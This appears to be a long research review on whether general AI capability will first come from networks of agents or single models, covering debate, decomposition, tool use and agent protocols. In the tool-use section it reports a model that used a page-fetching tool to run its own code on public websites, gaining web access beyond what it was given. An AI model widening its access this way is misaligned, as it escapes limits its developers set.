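*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an analysis of nine studies of multi-agent systems, reports that the gains in the Google study level off once a single agent gets about 45% of the tasks right. This seems to count against the collective-first claim, because a model close to AGI would get far more than 45% right on most tasks.

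Sajjadi Mohammadabadi has a simple model of discussion that suggests why returns might fall, though it was not fitted to the Google results. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with the wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. Discussion then lowers the group's average accuracy whenever the accuracy starts above

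$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

For example, if a is 20% and b is 10%, p* is two thirds. A group that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 55% after one round. A group that starts at 80% falls to 76%, because it has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. The model assumes that a and b stay the same however many peers are right, which is doubtful, but the basic effect doesn't seem to depend on that.

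If a nearly general model could tell which tasks it does badly, it could avoid this problem by consulting other agents only on those tasks, where complementary skills would matter anyway. The 45% figure is therefore a reason not to have agents discuss everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that a network could fill a few remaining gaps.

### Giving one agent the same budget

In many comparisons, groups do better simply because they use more computation. Five agents that debate for two rounds make about ten calls to a model, while the usual baseline makes one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the agents use still more computation to read one another's messages. If prompts and answers are equally long, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers.

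A fairer baseline lets a single model answer several times and takes a majority vote. In the nine studies, 123 of the comparisons where a group beat a single answer also included this baseline, and the group's advantage disappeared in 53 of them. Across comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models.

Choi and colleagues (2025) found that debate made a group of five agents less accurate than a majority vote on their first answers, and took more computation. Across 14 combinations of models and tests, the vote was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the debate and 67.0% for a single answer.

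In theory, agents that all see the same evidence should gain little from discussing it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if the agents have no relevant evidence beyond what they share, their conversation can't add any information about the answer, because each message comes only from that evidence, earlier messages and chance. The conversation may still help an agent use the evidence better, but thinking for longer may also do that.

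By the same reasoning, a network can help when its agents have different information to combine. Suppose three agents each see one coin and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. No one coin or pair of coins gives any clue, but all three together give the answer. A single agent that saw all three coins would do just as well. Models with different training are arguably in a similar position to the three agents even when they read the same prompt, because each has learned things the others haven't. Copies of one model are in that position only if they are given different evidence.

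Agents may also fail to use the complementary evidence they have. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, copies of one openly available model each received part of the evidence for a four-choice question and then debated. The debate did better than a vote that took less computation, but it still scored below chance. Better models might succeed, since the experiment tested only one, but the result shows that a large theoretical envelope can have very little practical value.

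### What another agent is worth

For copies, a separate question is how much capability each additional agent buys. Toby Ord, a philosopher who also studies trends in AI, analysed this in *Swarm Scaling* (2026). As Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports, Ord compares adding agents with letting one agent use more tokens. His result amounts to the following rule:

$$\text{equivalent tokens for one agent} = N^{\lambda} \times T$$

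Here N is the number of agents and T is the number of tokens each uses. If λ were 1, ten agents would be worth as much as one agent that thought ten times as long. Ord finds that they are worth only as much as one agent that thinks three to five times as long, and Imas and colleagues give his range for λ as 0.48 to 0.68. In one comparison, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so they could in theory finish in half the time.

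If the same rule held for the 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes run, which is a long way to extrapolate, they would match one agent that thought for 83 to 525 times as long. A single agent would then have needed about ten months to five years to do the work of the 88-hour run, but the group would have used 19 to 120 times as many tokens.

Imas and colleagues treat λ as an estimate of how well current AI agents coordinate. Their formula would then put the best group size at only two to four agents. That estimate is weak, because the constant 1.75 is illustrative and λ measures equivalent tokens, not output. They also point out that λ understates a group's economic value because it leaves out speed.

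The writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about groups. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam (2026) argues that adding agents mostly speeds up work, while the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He is writing about superintelligence and admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. His conclusion is consistent with Ord's, because longer thinking by one agent also has steeply diminishing returns. Ten agents are equivalent to one agent thinking three to five times as long, which may improve results on a hard problem only slightly.

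### Can AI agents coordinate better than people?

The best reply to this evidence is that it comes from immature technology, and AI agents have advantages no human team has. People have limited attention, know things they can't put into words, and care about their own careers. Imas and colleagues argue that AI agents need not have these problems. Copies of a model have the same weights and represent information the same way. They can pass on a whole codebase or a full context where people would write a summary, and they can all pursue one objective. A developer can start thousands of them to explore different approaches while sharing verified results in real time.

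This is a good argument that y could exceed 1 some day, though Imas and colleagues leave that as an empirical question. The advantages have not yet shown up clearly in measurements. Clark notes that groups of agents have diminishing returns, much like human teams, an effect economists describe with a "stepping on toes" parameter. He expects returns to improve as developers learn to make agents coordinate productively.

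There is also a limit to how much agents can share. In a comment on his results, Ord gives the example of a model with a context window of 1 million tokens. Ten agents that each produce 900,000 tokens of reasoning can't read one another's work in full, so they have to exchange summaries, and some detail is lost at each handoff. He adds that a single agent has a similar problem once it fills its own context and has to summarize what it did. He therefore thinks groups may become competitive on tasks that need many millions of tokens, which are longer than the usual measurements cover.

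Better training could also improve coordination, although it isn't easy. Imas and colleagues report a finding by OpenAI researchers that agents trained together readily settle into working independently instead of dividing the labour. But in *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) now thinks that AI can learn to organize work, and that he was wrong to expect that people would have to design groups of agents as carefully as they build companies. If Mollick is right, groups will improve, but the coordination skill will belong to the models, which supports the generalist-first side.

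A more basic problem with using these advantages to defend the argument from complementary skills is that they belong mainly to copies of the same model. Different models don't represent information in the same way, so a direct link between two of them requires a trained translator, such as the fuser in Cache-to-Cache. Copies have no skills to add to one another, so complementary skills require different models, and the agents with the most to add are the hardest to coordinate.

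Specialists derived from one general model might be a compromise, since they would have different skills but still represent information in similar ways. However, as with Barnett's adapted models, much of their breadth would come from that general model.

### Which version survives

A network of specialists could cover the widest range of tasks, but only if routing is nearly perfect and the tasks separate cleanly. It is also poorly suited to long sequential work that spans many fields, because no narrow specialist can do all of it and the Google study suggests that passing it between agents makes the result worse. A network of copies of one model can work faster, which matters only if the definition of AGI includes a time limit, and can perhaps handle tasks too long for one context window.

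The mixed-generalist version holds up best because each member can handle a long job alone and consult another model on the parts it does badly, if those parts can be separated from the rest. Consulting another model might make up for a gap in medical knowledge, but it would not fix an inability to keep a plan consistent for a week. Measured gains from mixing frontier models would be the most direct evidence for this version.

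But mixed generalists have less to gain from one another. Take two models with skills of (8, 6) and (6, 8), and suppose that AGI requires a 7 in both skills. Each model has a competence of 6.86, the harmonic mean of its skills. Together they score 7 if their skills average, a gain of 2%, or 8 if every task reaches the better model, a gain of 17%. The coder and the writer could lose half of their combined competence to poor coordination and still be better off together. These two models would be better off apart if they lost more than about 2% when their skills average, or about a seventh when every task reaches the better model.

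## Breaking long tasks into steps for separate agents

A network might also reach AGI first because it can complete longer tasks than any of its members can. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. People routinely do work with thousands of steps, so a model could be capable of every step of a job and still fall short of AGI. According to the decomposition argument, someone can split a long job into steps that limited agents do reliably, so that together they finish a job none could finish alone.

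Long tasks fail for several reasons, though, and splitting doesn't help with all of them. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, distinguish three: a longer task gives ordinary errors more chances to occur, it may contain harder steps, and earlier work can make later work harder, for example because the agent has to read an ever longer history. They propose measuring an agent on each stage separately and predicting its success on the whole task from those results. If each of ten stages succeeds 95% of the time, the predicted success rate is 60%. If the agent actually completes the whole task 40% of the time, something about doing the stages in sequence has lowered its success rate. A fresh agent for each stage might recover that difference, but the success rate would not exceed 60% unless the stages became more reliable.

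### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) made the steps more reliable by having agents vote. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Models that wrote out the whole solution at once usually managed five or six disks, and their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

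Meyerson and colleagues used a separate agent for every move. Each agent receives a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, and both go to the next agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model.

For each move, the system collects answers until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

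$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Suppose each answer is wrong one time in a thousand. Without voting, the agents would make about 1,000 mistakes in a million moves. Requiring a lead of three votes (k = 3) cuts the chance of a mistake to about one in a billion per move, so the agents would solve the whole puzzle without a mistake 99.9% of the time. A task with a billion steps would need a lead of only four votes for the same result. The actual run used k = 3 and also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. It finished without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

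The Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to split into steps. The disk positions record everything that matters, so nothing is lost when one agent hands off to the next. The prompt included the strategy, so no agent had to work out how to divide the task. The moves are about equally easy, and the model's mistakes were mostly random. When GPT-4.1 mini made two attempts at the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong twice. Voting depends on this randomness, because a mistake the model makes every time will win the vote.

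Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such repeated mistakes in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to change places by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces on each side, it takes only 195 moves, but the reasoning model o4-mini never solved it with one agent per move and a similar voting rule. The model made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, and later agents could not undo those errors. Pushkin and Abbé raised o4-mini's success rate to 76% by partly reversing the split. When the votes on a move disagree, agents plan eight moves ahead, which helps them notice when a move that looks good leads to trouble later.

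They also found that different models struggle with largely different moves. This gives some support to the mixed-generalist version of the collective-first claim, since a second model might get past a move that the first always gets wrong. They suggest combining models for this reason, but they report results for only one model at a time.

Neither study let the models use tools. Pushkin and Abbé note that models that fail at such puzzles can write a short program that prints the whole solution. A single agent with a code interpreter therefore doesn't need a million other agents to solve the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and regard the puzzle as a test of whether agents can follow a long procedure exactly. Their result is good evidence that agents can, but it doesn't show that a network can do a job that a single agent with tools can't.

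### The data processing objection

An objection from information theory suggests that splitting a task should never help. Suppose one agent reads a 40-page case file and writes a one-page summary for a second agent, which answers a question about the case. The summary may omit something important, and it can't contain any evidence that wasn't in the file. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state this formally. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M the messages that agents pass on. Since M is a function of C, perhaps with some randomness added, the data processing inequality applies:

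$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This means the lowest error rate achievable from the full context is no higher than the lowest achievable from the messages, because an agent with the full context could always write the messages itself, ignore everything else, and answer exactly as the second agent would.

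Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five kinds of agent group on questions that require chaining several facts together. They used models from three families and gave every system the same limit on "thinking tokens", the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent scored 41.8% on average. A chain of agents that each did one step averaged 37.9%, and debate, the best kind of group, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, several groups came within a percentage point of the single agent, but none overtook it on average. Groups did clearly better only with 100 tokens, too few for any of the systems to reason usefully.

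The proof assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this, and they tested what happens when it can't. When they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the chain of agents did better than the single agent. When they instead added a few irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead. Their questions were also fairly short, so an agent had little chance to lose track of its own earlier work.

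A summary can be more useful to a real model than the original text, because real models read imperfectly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could learn as much from an encrypted message as from the decrypted one. For anyone else, decryption makes the information usable, even though it adds no information in the inequality's sense. Summarizing a long file may similarly help a model that would otherwise overlook the relevant page. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says his proof about discussion also holds only for ideal readers.

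### Attention and handoffs

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, reconcile the two results with a model in which splitting a task has a benefit and a drawback. A single agent becomes less accurate as its context fills up, which they call the attention tax. A chain of agents avoids much of this decline because each agent starts with a fresh context, but the chain loses some information at every handoff.

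Their example is an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction per step. They measure unreliability as a loss, −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the chance that a step fails. Losses add up over a task, and a task with total loss G succeeds with probability e⁻ᴳ. For small numbers the loss is nearly the same as the failure rate, so a loss of 0.01 means a failure rate of about 1%. With c tokens in its context, the agent's loss on a step is

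$$g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005\,c$$

The task description takes up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. The agent therefore fails on about 1% of first transactions and 19% of hundredth ones. Its total loss over L transactions is

$$G(L) = 0.007L + 0.001L(L+1)$$

For 100 transactions this is 0.7 + 10.1 = 10.8, so the agent gets through the whole ledger about 0.002% of the time.

Now suppose each agent handles five transactions and then writes a 300-token summary for the next. The first agent's loss is 0.065. Each of the other 19 has a loss of 0.0725, because it also reads the summary, and each handoff adds 0.02. The total is 0.065 + 19 × 0.0925, or about 1.82, and the chain succeeds 16% of the time.

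| Transactions | One agent | Five per agent | One per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 82.5% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 41% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 4.8% |

With up to five transactions, the five-step chain is just a single agent. With six or seven, the handoff costs slightly more than it saves, and from eight onwards the chain is better. A chain with a new agent for every transaction doesn't overtake the single agent until the 22nd, because it pays for so many handoffs. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is roughly

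$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}$$

where h is the loss per handoff, λ is the extra loss per token of context, and k is the number of tokens each step adds. In the example this gives about 4.5 steps.

Tran and Kiela's result corresponds to λ = 0, where a longer context does no harm. Handoffs can then only hurt performance, so a single agent is always at least as good. The Towers of Hanoi is close to the opposite case, h = 0, where the finest possible split is best. Over a million steps, h has to be tiny, because a loss of even one in ten thousand per handoff would ruin the run however well the agents voted.

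The numbers in the ledger example are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also ran a real version with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so the agent had to remember the amounts. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. Anchan and Sen calculated from these failure rates and a separate measurement of the loss at handoffs that a chain of agents handling five transactions each should start to outperform the single agent at about ten transactions. They then tested both on 100 ledgers of each length.

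| Transactions | One agent: final balance correct | Chain: final balance correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

A related measure left out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too. On that measure, the chain's success rate was within 9 percentage points of the calculated rate at every length. With 100 transactions, the chain also processed only about a tenth as many tokens as the single agent, because the single agent had to reprocess its growing history at every step.

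The experiment supports the model, but calling the result a prediction overstates that support. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the calculation only after all the runs were complete, and they did not test any ledger short enough for the single agent to win. Their estimate of the handoff loss is so uncertain that the true loss could be zero. They also used one small language model with little room for reasoning, and a frontier model would probably lose accuracy more slowly.

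It's also unclear whether agents get worse because the context gets longer. In the ledger test, the context and the number of completed steps grew together. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates the two and reports that limiting the context made agents worse, which suggests that the number of steps is the cause. Limiting the context may have removed information the agents needed. *T1* (2026), which describes how to train agents for long tasks in a computer terminal, gives an example of the effect of losing such information. A configuration mistake caused 98.3% of attempts to write full summaries to fail. The agents then repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

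The model also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes this as a useful starting assumption but not an established law, because long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely. If failures cluster in a few difficult ledgers, a single agent will complete more of the other ledgers than the model predicts.

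### Fresh contexts, not specialists

The million-step run and the ledger test each used a single model for all their agents. The chains did better because each agent started with a short context, and no agent had knowledge the others lacked. The argument from decomposition therefore supports the copies version of the collective-first claim but gives little support to the specialist version.

Breaking a long task into steps may not require several agents in any interesting sense. Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent that clears its context between parts of a job gets the same benefit as separate agents, and they call the second agent "incidental". If agents are counted by their contexts, an agent that writes itself notes and starts again has become two agents, but there is still only one model, so people on both sides of the debate could claim such a system as an example of their view.

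Still, the copies version could be true. Suppose a model can do every step of a week-long project but loses track after a day. A chain of copies with good notes might finish the project, and if the model lacked only endurance, the chain would be AGI before any single agent was. How long this advantage would last depends on how quickly models improve at using long contexts. In the ledger example, if accuracy fell only a tenth as fast with each token of context, a chain with one transaction per agent would overtake the single agent at 202 transactions instead of 22.

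Splitting a task can't make up for a skill that every agent lacks. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which a system had to follow investors' transactions through long tables of prices. Experts divided the task by investor and set up separate agents to extract the figures and do the calculations. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, but the older GPT-4o's rose only from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it often failed even at the short steps. Six automated methods for organizing agents gained at most 6.6 points on the same task. Much of GPT-5's improvement therefore depended on people who knew where to divide the task.

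### Tasks that resist splitting

Some tasks are hard to split because the parts depend on one another. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, analyse three kinds of task for idealized language models that each hold a different part of the input:

- Looking up a fact needs almost no communication, because the agent that has the fact can simply report it.
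- Keeping track of a changing state can go faster with more agents. To find out whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, each agent can count its own stretch and report "odd" or "even".
- Following a chain of facts needs communication at every link. If one agent knows who Bob's boss is and another knows who the boss's friends are, the second can't start until the first has answered.

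In the last case, adding agents lets the group hold more text but doesn't make it faster in the worst case. They also prove that one agent can imitate any such group by taking each member's part in turn, with about the same total computation. Splitting a task can therefore save time or get around a limited context, but these idealized agents can't solve anything together that one couldn't solve alone with enough time and room. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends using them for clearly defined tasks that can run in parallel. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, so the task has to be worth the cost.

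In the example of Bob's boss, everyone at least knows from the start what the two parts are, but often nobody knows how a task will divide. Someone trying to find out why a program crashes can't list the steps beforehand, because the result of each test determines what to try next. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a system of agents for scientific research, makes the same point about long projects, where an intermediate result can change how the rest of the work should be divided. Richard Ngo had similar difficulty dividing up the writing of an essay, because his overall view of the subject kept changing as he wrote.

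Handoffs are harder in such tasks too, because an agent can't write a good summary without knowing what its successor will need. The ledger test avoided this problem because transactions never referred back more than twelve steps, and each agent had instructions to record the last twelve transactions and every amount still on hold. An accountant can't be sure which old receipt an auditor will ask for. An agent can pass on everything to be safe, but then its successor no longer has a fresh context.

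Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their experiment tested execution, which they distinguish from insight, including the ability to find the plan. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided in any way that a system could feasibly find. They have also tried a more general version, in which some agents propose ways to divide a problem and others vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. But multiplication is an easy test of insight, because schoolchildren learn how to divide it into steps. On an unfamiliar task, most of the agents might vote for the same bad plan, just as o4-mini kept choosing the same wrong moves.

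## What tool use shows

A language model that answers without working through the steps often gets a long multiplication wrong. It has no access to today's news, because its training ended months ago, and it may miss a gap in a proof. With a calculator, a search engine and a proof checker, the same model can do all three jobs. Competence therefore seems to belong already to the combination and not to the model. An agent network would then just extend the combination, with other agents in place of the calculator. Tomašev and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they count access to tools among the things that agents can offer one another.

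### One tool call, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent to multiply 48,317 by 9,264.

1. The scaffold puts a description of each available tool into the model's context, along with the question. For a calculator, this might be a name, a sentence about what it does, and the kind of input it accepts.
2. The model chooses what to do next. It can start writing an answer or write a request for a tool.
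3. If it chooses the calculator, it writes the request in a fixed format that ordinary software can read, such as `{"tool": "calculator", "expression": "48317 * 9264"}`.
4. The scaffold recognizes the format, pauses the model and sends the expression to the calculator, which returns 447,608,688.
5. The scaffold adds this number to the context, and the model continues. It can answer, call another tool, or notice that the result looks wrong and try again.

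The model only writes text. The calculator does the arithmetic in step 4, but the model decides whether to call it and how to interpret the result. The same five steps work for a search engine, a database or a program the model has just written. Common protocols now let developers connect one tool to many agents.

### The same model with and without tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives results on five tests with and without tools.

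| Test | Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of subjects | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| ArXivMath | Problems from recent mathematics papers | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| Chartography | Reading specialized charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Writing code that reproduces a machine part from pictures | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf | Working with long professional documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

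The benefit of tools ranges from nothing to a doubling of the score. On ArXivMath, which has 49 problems, tools added little more than one correct answer. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was small partly because its designers wanted questions that nobody could answer with a quick search. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the test.

The large gain on Chartography came from tools, not from a specialist in reading charts. The model got an image cropper and a container (an isolated computing environment) with the picture and standard programming libraries inside, so it could write its own programs to crop and analyse the chart. On BenchCAD, which scores how much the model's part and the real one overlap in volume, the same kind of tools mostly supplied feedback by letting the model look at its draft, which it could then correct.

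The tools alone would score zero on Chartography, so the extra 43.6 points measure what this model can do with these tools, including how well it programs. One can separate the model's contribution from the tools' by giving different models the same tools. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored almost the same on BenchCAD without tools, at 0.376 and 0.366. With tools, Fable 5 rose to 0.675 and Opus 5 to 0.821, so Opus 5 gained about 50% more than Fable 5 from the same tools.

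On Chartography, by contrast, Opus 5 was 13 points behind Fable 5.1 without tools but only about 3 points behind with them. The tools made up for most of its weakness at reading charts by eye, presumably because both models program well enough to measure a chart instead. This supports the idea that tools can fill a gap in a model's abilities, as long as the model has the other skills needed to use them.

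Newer models may also gain less from tools. On the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, tools added 4.1 points for Fable 5.1 but 7.9 points for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, lists the earlier model's scores as 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The two models' gains aren't directly comparable, because the earlier model could use up to 3 million tokens per question and the later one only 1 million.

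The rest of the scaffold can matter as much as any tool. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model did with two scaffolds on a test that requires it to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, when the scaffold preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. The gain came from better memory, without a second agent or any specialist knowledge.

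In another part of the patchwork hypothesis, Tomašev and colleagues argue that developers build scaffolds for particular domains, which can make an agent worse at other tasks and so, in practice, a specialist. Agents built on similar models might then have complementary skills. That does happen, but the scaffold that worked best for Astra was general. Some specialized scaffolds also become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even with helper tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it with a minimal, vision-only harness.

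### From a calculator to another agent

A calculator multiplies whatever numbers it is given, so the agent that calls it has to choose the right ones. A search engine can return pages that contradict each other, and the agent has to work out which are accurate.

Proof checkers are a harder case, because they do something that looks like judging. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced that the model had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means writing it in a language that a computer can check line by line. A checker can establish more reliably than any mathematician that each line follows from earlier ones. But it doesn't find the lines, and it can't tell whether the formal statement at the top is the theorem people had in mind, so somebody else has to do both.

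If tools supplied most of the competence, an agent with every tool it needed should do well. AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier, comes close to checking this. It puts an agent in a simulated company with 47 applications and gives it one instruction, such as a request to update customer records. The agent has to find the right functions, make dozens of calls that depend on one another, follow the company's policies and ignore planted distractions. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5.1 completed 31.4% of the tasks, compared with 26.9% for Opus 5 and 17.1% for Fable 5. One wrong record fails the whole task, so these figures understate how much of the work the models got right. Still, all three models differed in how well they used the same functions.

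The success of tool use therefore does not by itself show that general capability will first emerge from networks of agents. Whatever tools add to a network, they can usually add to a single agent too, as in the four-agent financial analysis.

The best reply is that some tools are now models. In one set-up in Anthropic's system card, a lead agent has a tool that creates other agents. The lead sends instructions, the tool immediately confirms that it has started a new agent, and that agent's final response arrives later as a message. This is much like calling a calculator, since the lead sends a request and gets text back. But the new agent can detect that the instructions make no sense and send back a question. This kind of tool supplies judgment, so the objection about calculators doesn't apply to it.

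Anthropic tried this arrangement on a test in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, without the source code. The group with a lead agent eventually scored higher than a single agent, and a separate team of five equal agents reached a score of 0.6 in half the single agent's time. Both groups used more tokens than the single agent to reach a given score. Fable 5.1 did nearly all the work in every arrangement, though, so the lead agent's helpers gave it only the judgment it already had. The result supports the copies version of the collective-first claim. For the specialist version, the tool would have to be a model with good judgment in a field where the caller has little, and the caller would still have to know when to consult it and whether to trust the answer. Researchers have trained small models to direct larger ones, so the caller may not need general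 competence to do this.

### Why tools might turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will outcompete those that only give answers. He uses "Tool AI" for any AI, however intelligent, that leaves the acting to people. Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that AGI should work this way, gave the example of Google Maps, which displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

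Branwen argues on economic grounds that a human supervisor becomes a bottleneck. If the supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the supervisor.

His history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs, shows how such a partnership can change. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people chose among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. Both sides of the dispute about AGI can find some support in this history. A combination can be stronger than its parts for years, which is all that the collective-first claim requires. But the human half was a generally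 intelligent player, and the partnership lost its advantage because one component, the program, improved.

Branwen's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question, and when to consult a database or run other software. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves in human games and reached professional level. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that never appeared in those games.

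Branwen also offers a short proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, which makes it a Tool AI, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best Tool AI, and better wherever actions help. The proof holds for the best possible systems but doesn't account for how hard they are to find. Branwen acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and he calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Language models get most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which involves no actions, and developers then train them to act. That combination fits his conclusion better than it fits his emphasis on reinforcement learning.

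Branwen counts the use of outside software as a skill that an agent learns. On that view, an agent that had learned to use a collection of passive services, like the one Drexler described, would outperform the collection alone, and the agent would be the general part of the system. But the argument applies to the services too. If a search service gives better results when it decides what to look up next, its developer has a reason to turn it into an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point: training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and companies want agents because their customers do. Branwen's argument is therefore a good reason to expect many agents, but not a reason to expect them to be narrow.

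### Models that make their own tools

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to use tools, and what a model learns about when to call a tool and what input to give it is stored in its weights. A model with a calculator is still a combination, but the skill that makes the combination work is in the model.

Models also write tools for themselves, as Fable 5.1 could do on the chart test. Anthropic found a less welcome example while preparing Humanity's Last Exam. A model with a tool for fetching web pages could send its own code to public websites that would run it, which let it make any web request. It could therefore run programs without an outside developer supplying a tool for that. In a milder case, ARC Prize says GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand on ARC-AGI-3 to keep track of how each environment worked.

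The ability to use software made for people also reduces the need for a market of outside specialists. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that Astra works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications, so developers don't have to build a special connection to each one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can also help install and test new software. Franzen adds that OpenAI thinks Astra probably marks the beginning of AGI. If OpenAI is right, general capability arrived in a model that can use ordinary tools.

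A model can write a program that measures a chart, but it can't produce a hospital's patient records, this morning's share prices or permission to make a bank transfer. A proof checker also gives less assurance if the model that wrote the proof wrote the checker too. Agents will probably keep getting data, access and independent checks from outside, and some of the suppliers may be agents themselves. But an ordinary database can provide an account balance without a specialist agent, and a single general agent can query that database as easily as a network can.

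## Interoperability protocols and network effects

Before an agent can query a company's database or pass work to another company's agent, developers have to connect the two systems. They used to write separate code for each connection, but can now use common standards, called protocols. The main two are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another.

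Tomašev and colleagues call these protocols a "critical enabler" of patchwork AGI, and think their spread may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents' own skills. They argue that standards make it easy to connect agents, and that each new agent then makes all the others more valuable.

### How MCP connects an agent to tools

In MCP, the application that runs the agent is the *host*, and a program that offers tools or data is a *server*. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps a separate connection to each server. An office assistant might have one connection to a calendar and another to a customer database.

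MCP standardizes the steps of an ordinary tool call, starting with how the host retrieves the list of available tools. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the host requests this list from a weather server, which returns one tool, `get_weather`, that takes a city or zip code. If a server needs more information during a call, such as the user's account name, it can request it, and the host resends the original request with the answer added. The list can also depend on the caller's permissions, so a manager and a trainee might see different tools on the same server.

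Servers can't read the whole conversation or look into one another. If a task needs both the calendar and the database, the host has to combine them. Since July 2026 each request has been self-contained, so a server no longer has to store earlier ones. An online shop's server can track a basket by returning an identifier, which the model includes in later requests. This keeps servers simple and leaves nearly all the coordination to the host and its model.

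### How A2A connects agents to one another

In Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, the example is a restaurant whose agent urgently needs an ingredient. With A2A, the order could go as follows:

1. A supplier publishes an *agent card*, a file that lists its agent's skills, where to send requests and how to log in. The card is normally at a fixed address on the supplier's website.
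2. The restaurant's agent reads the card, decides that the supplier looks suitable, and sends a message asking for, say, 40 kilos of tomatoes by noon.
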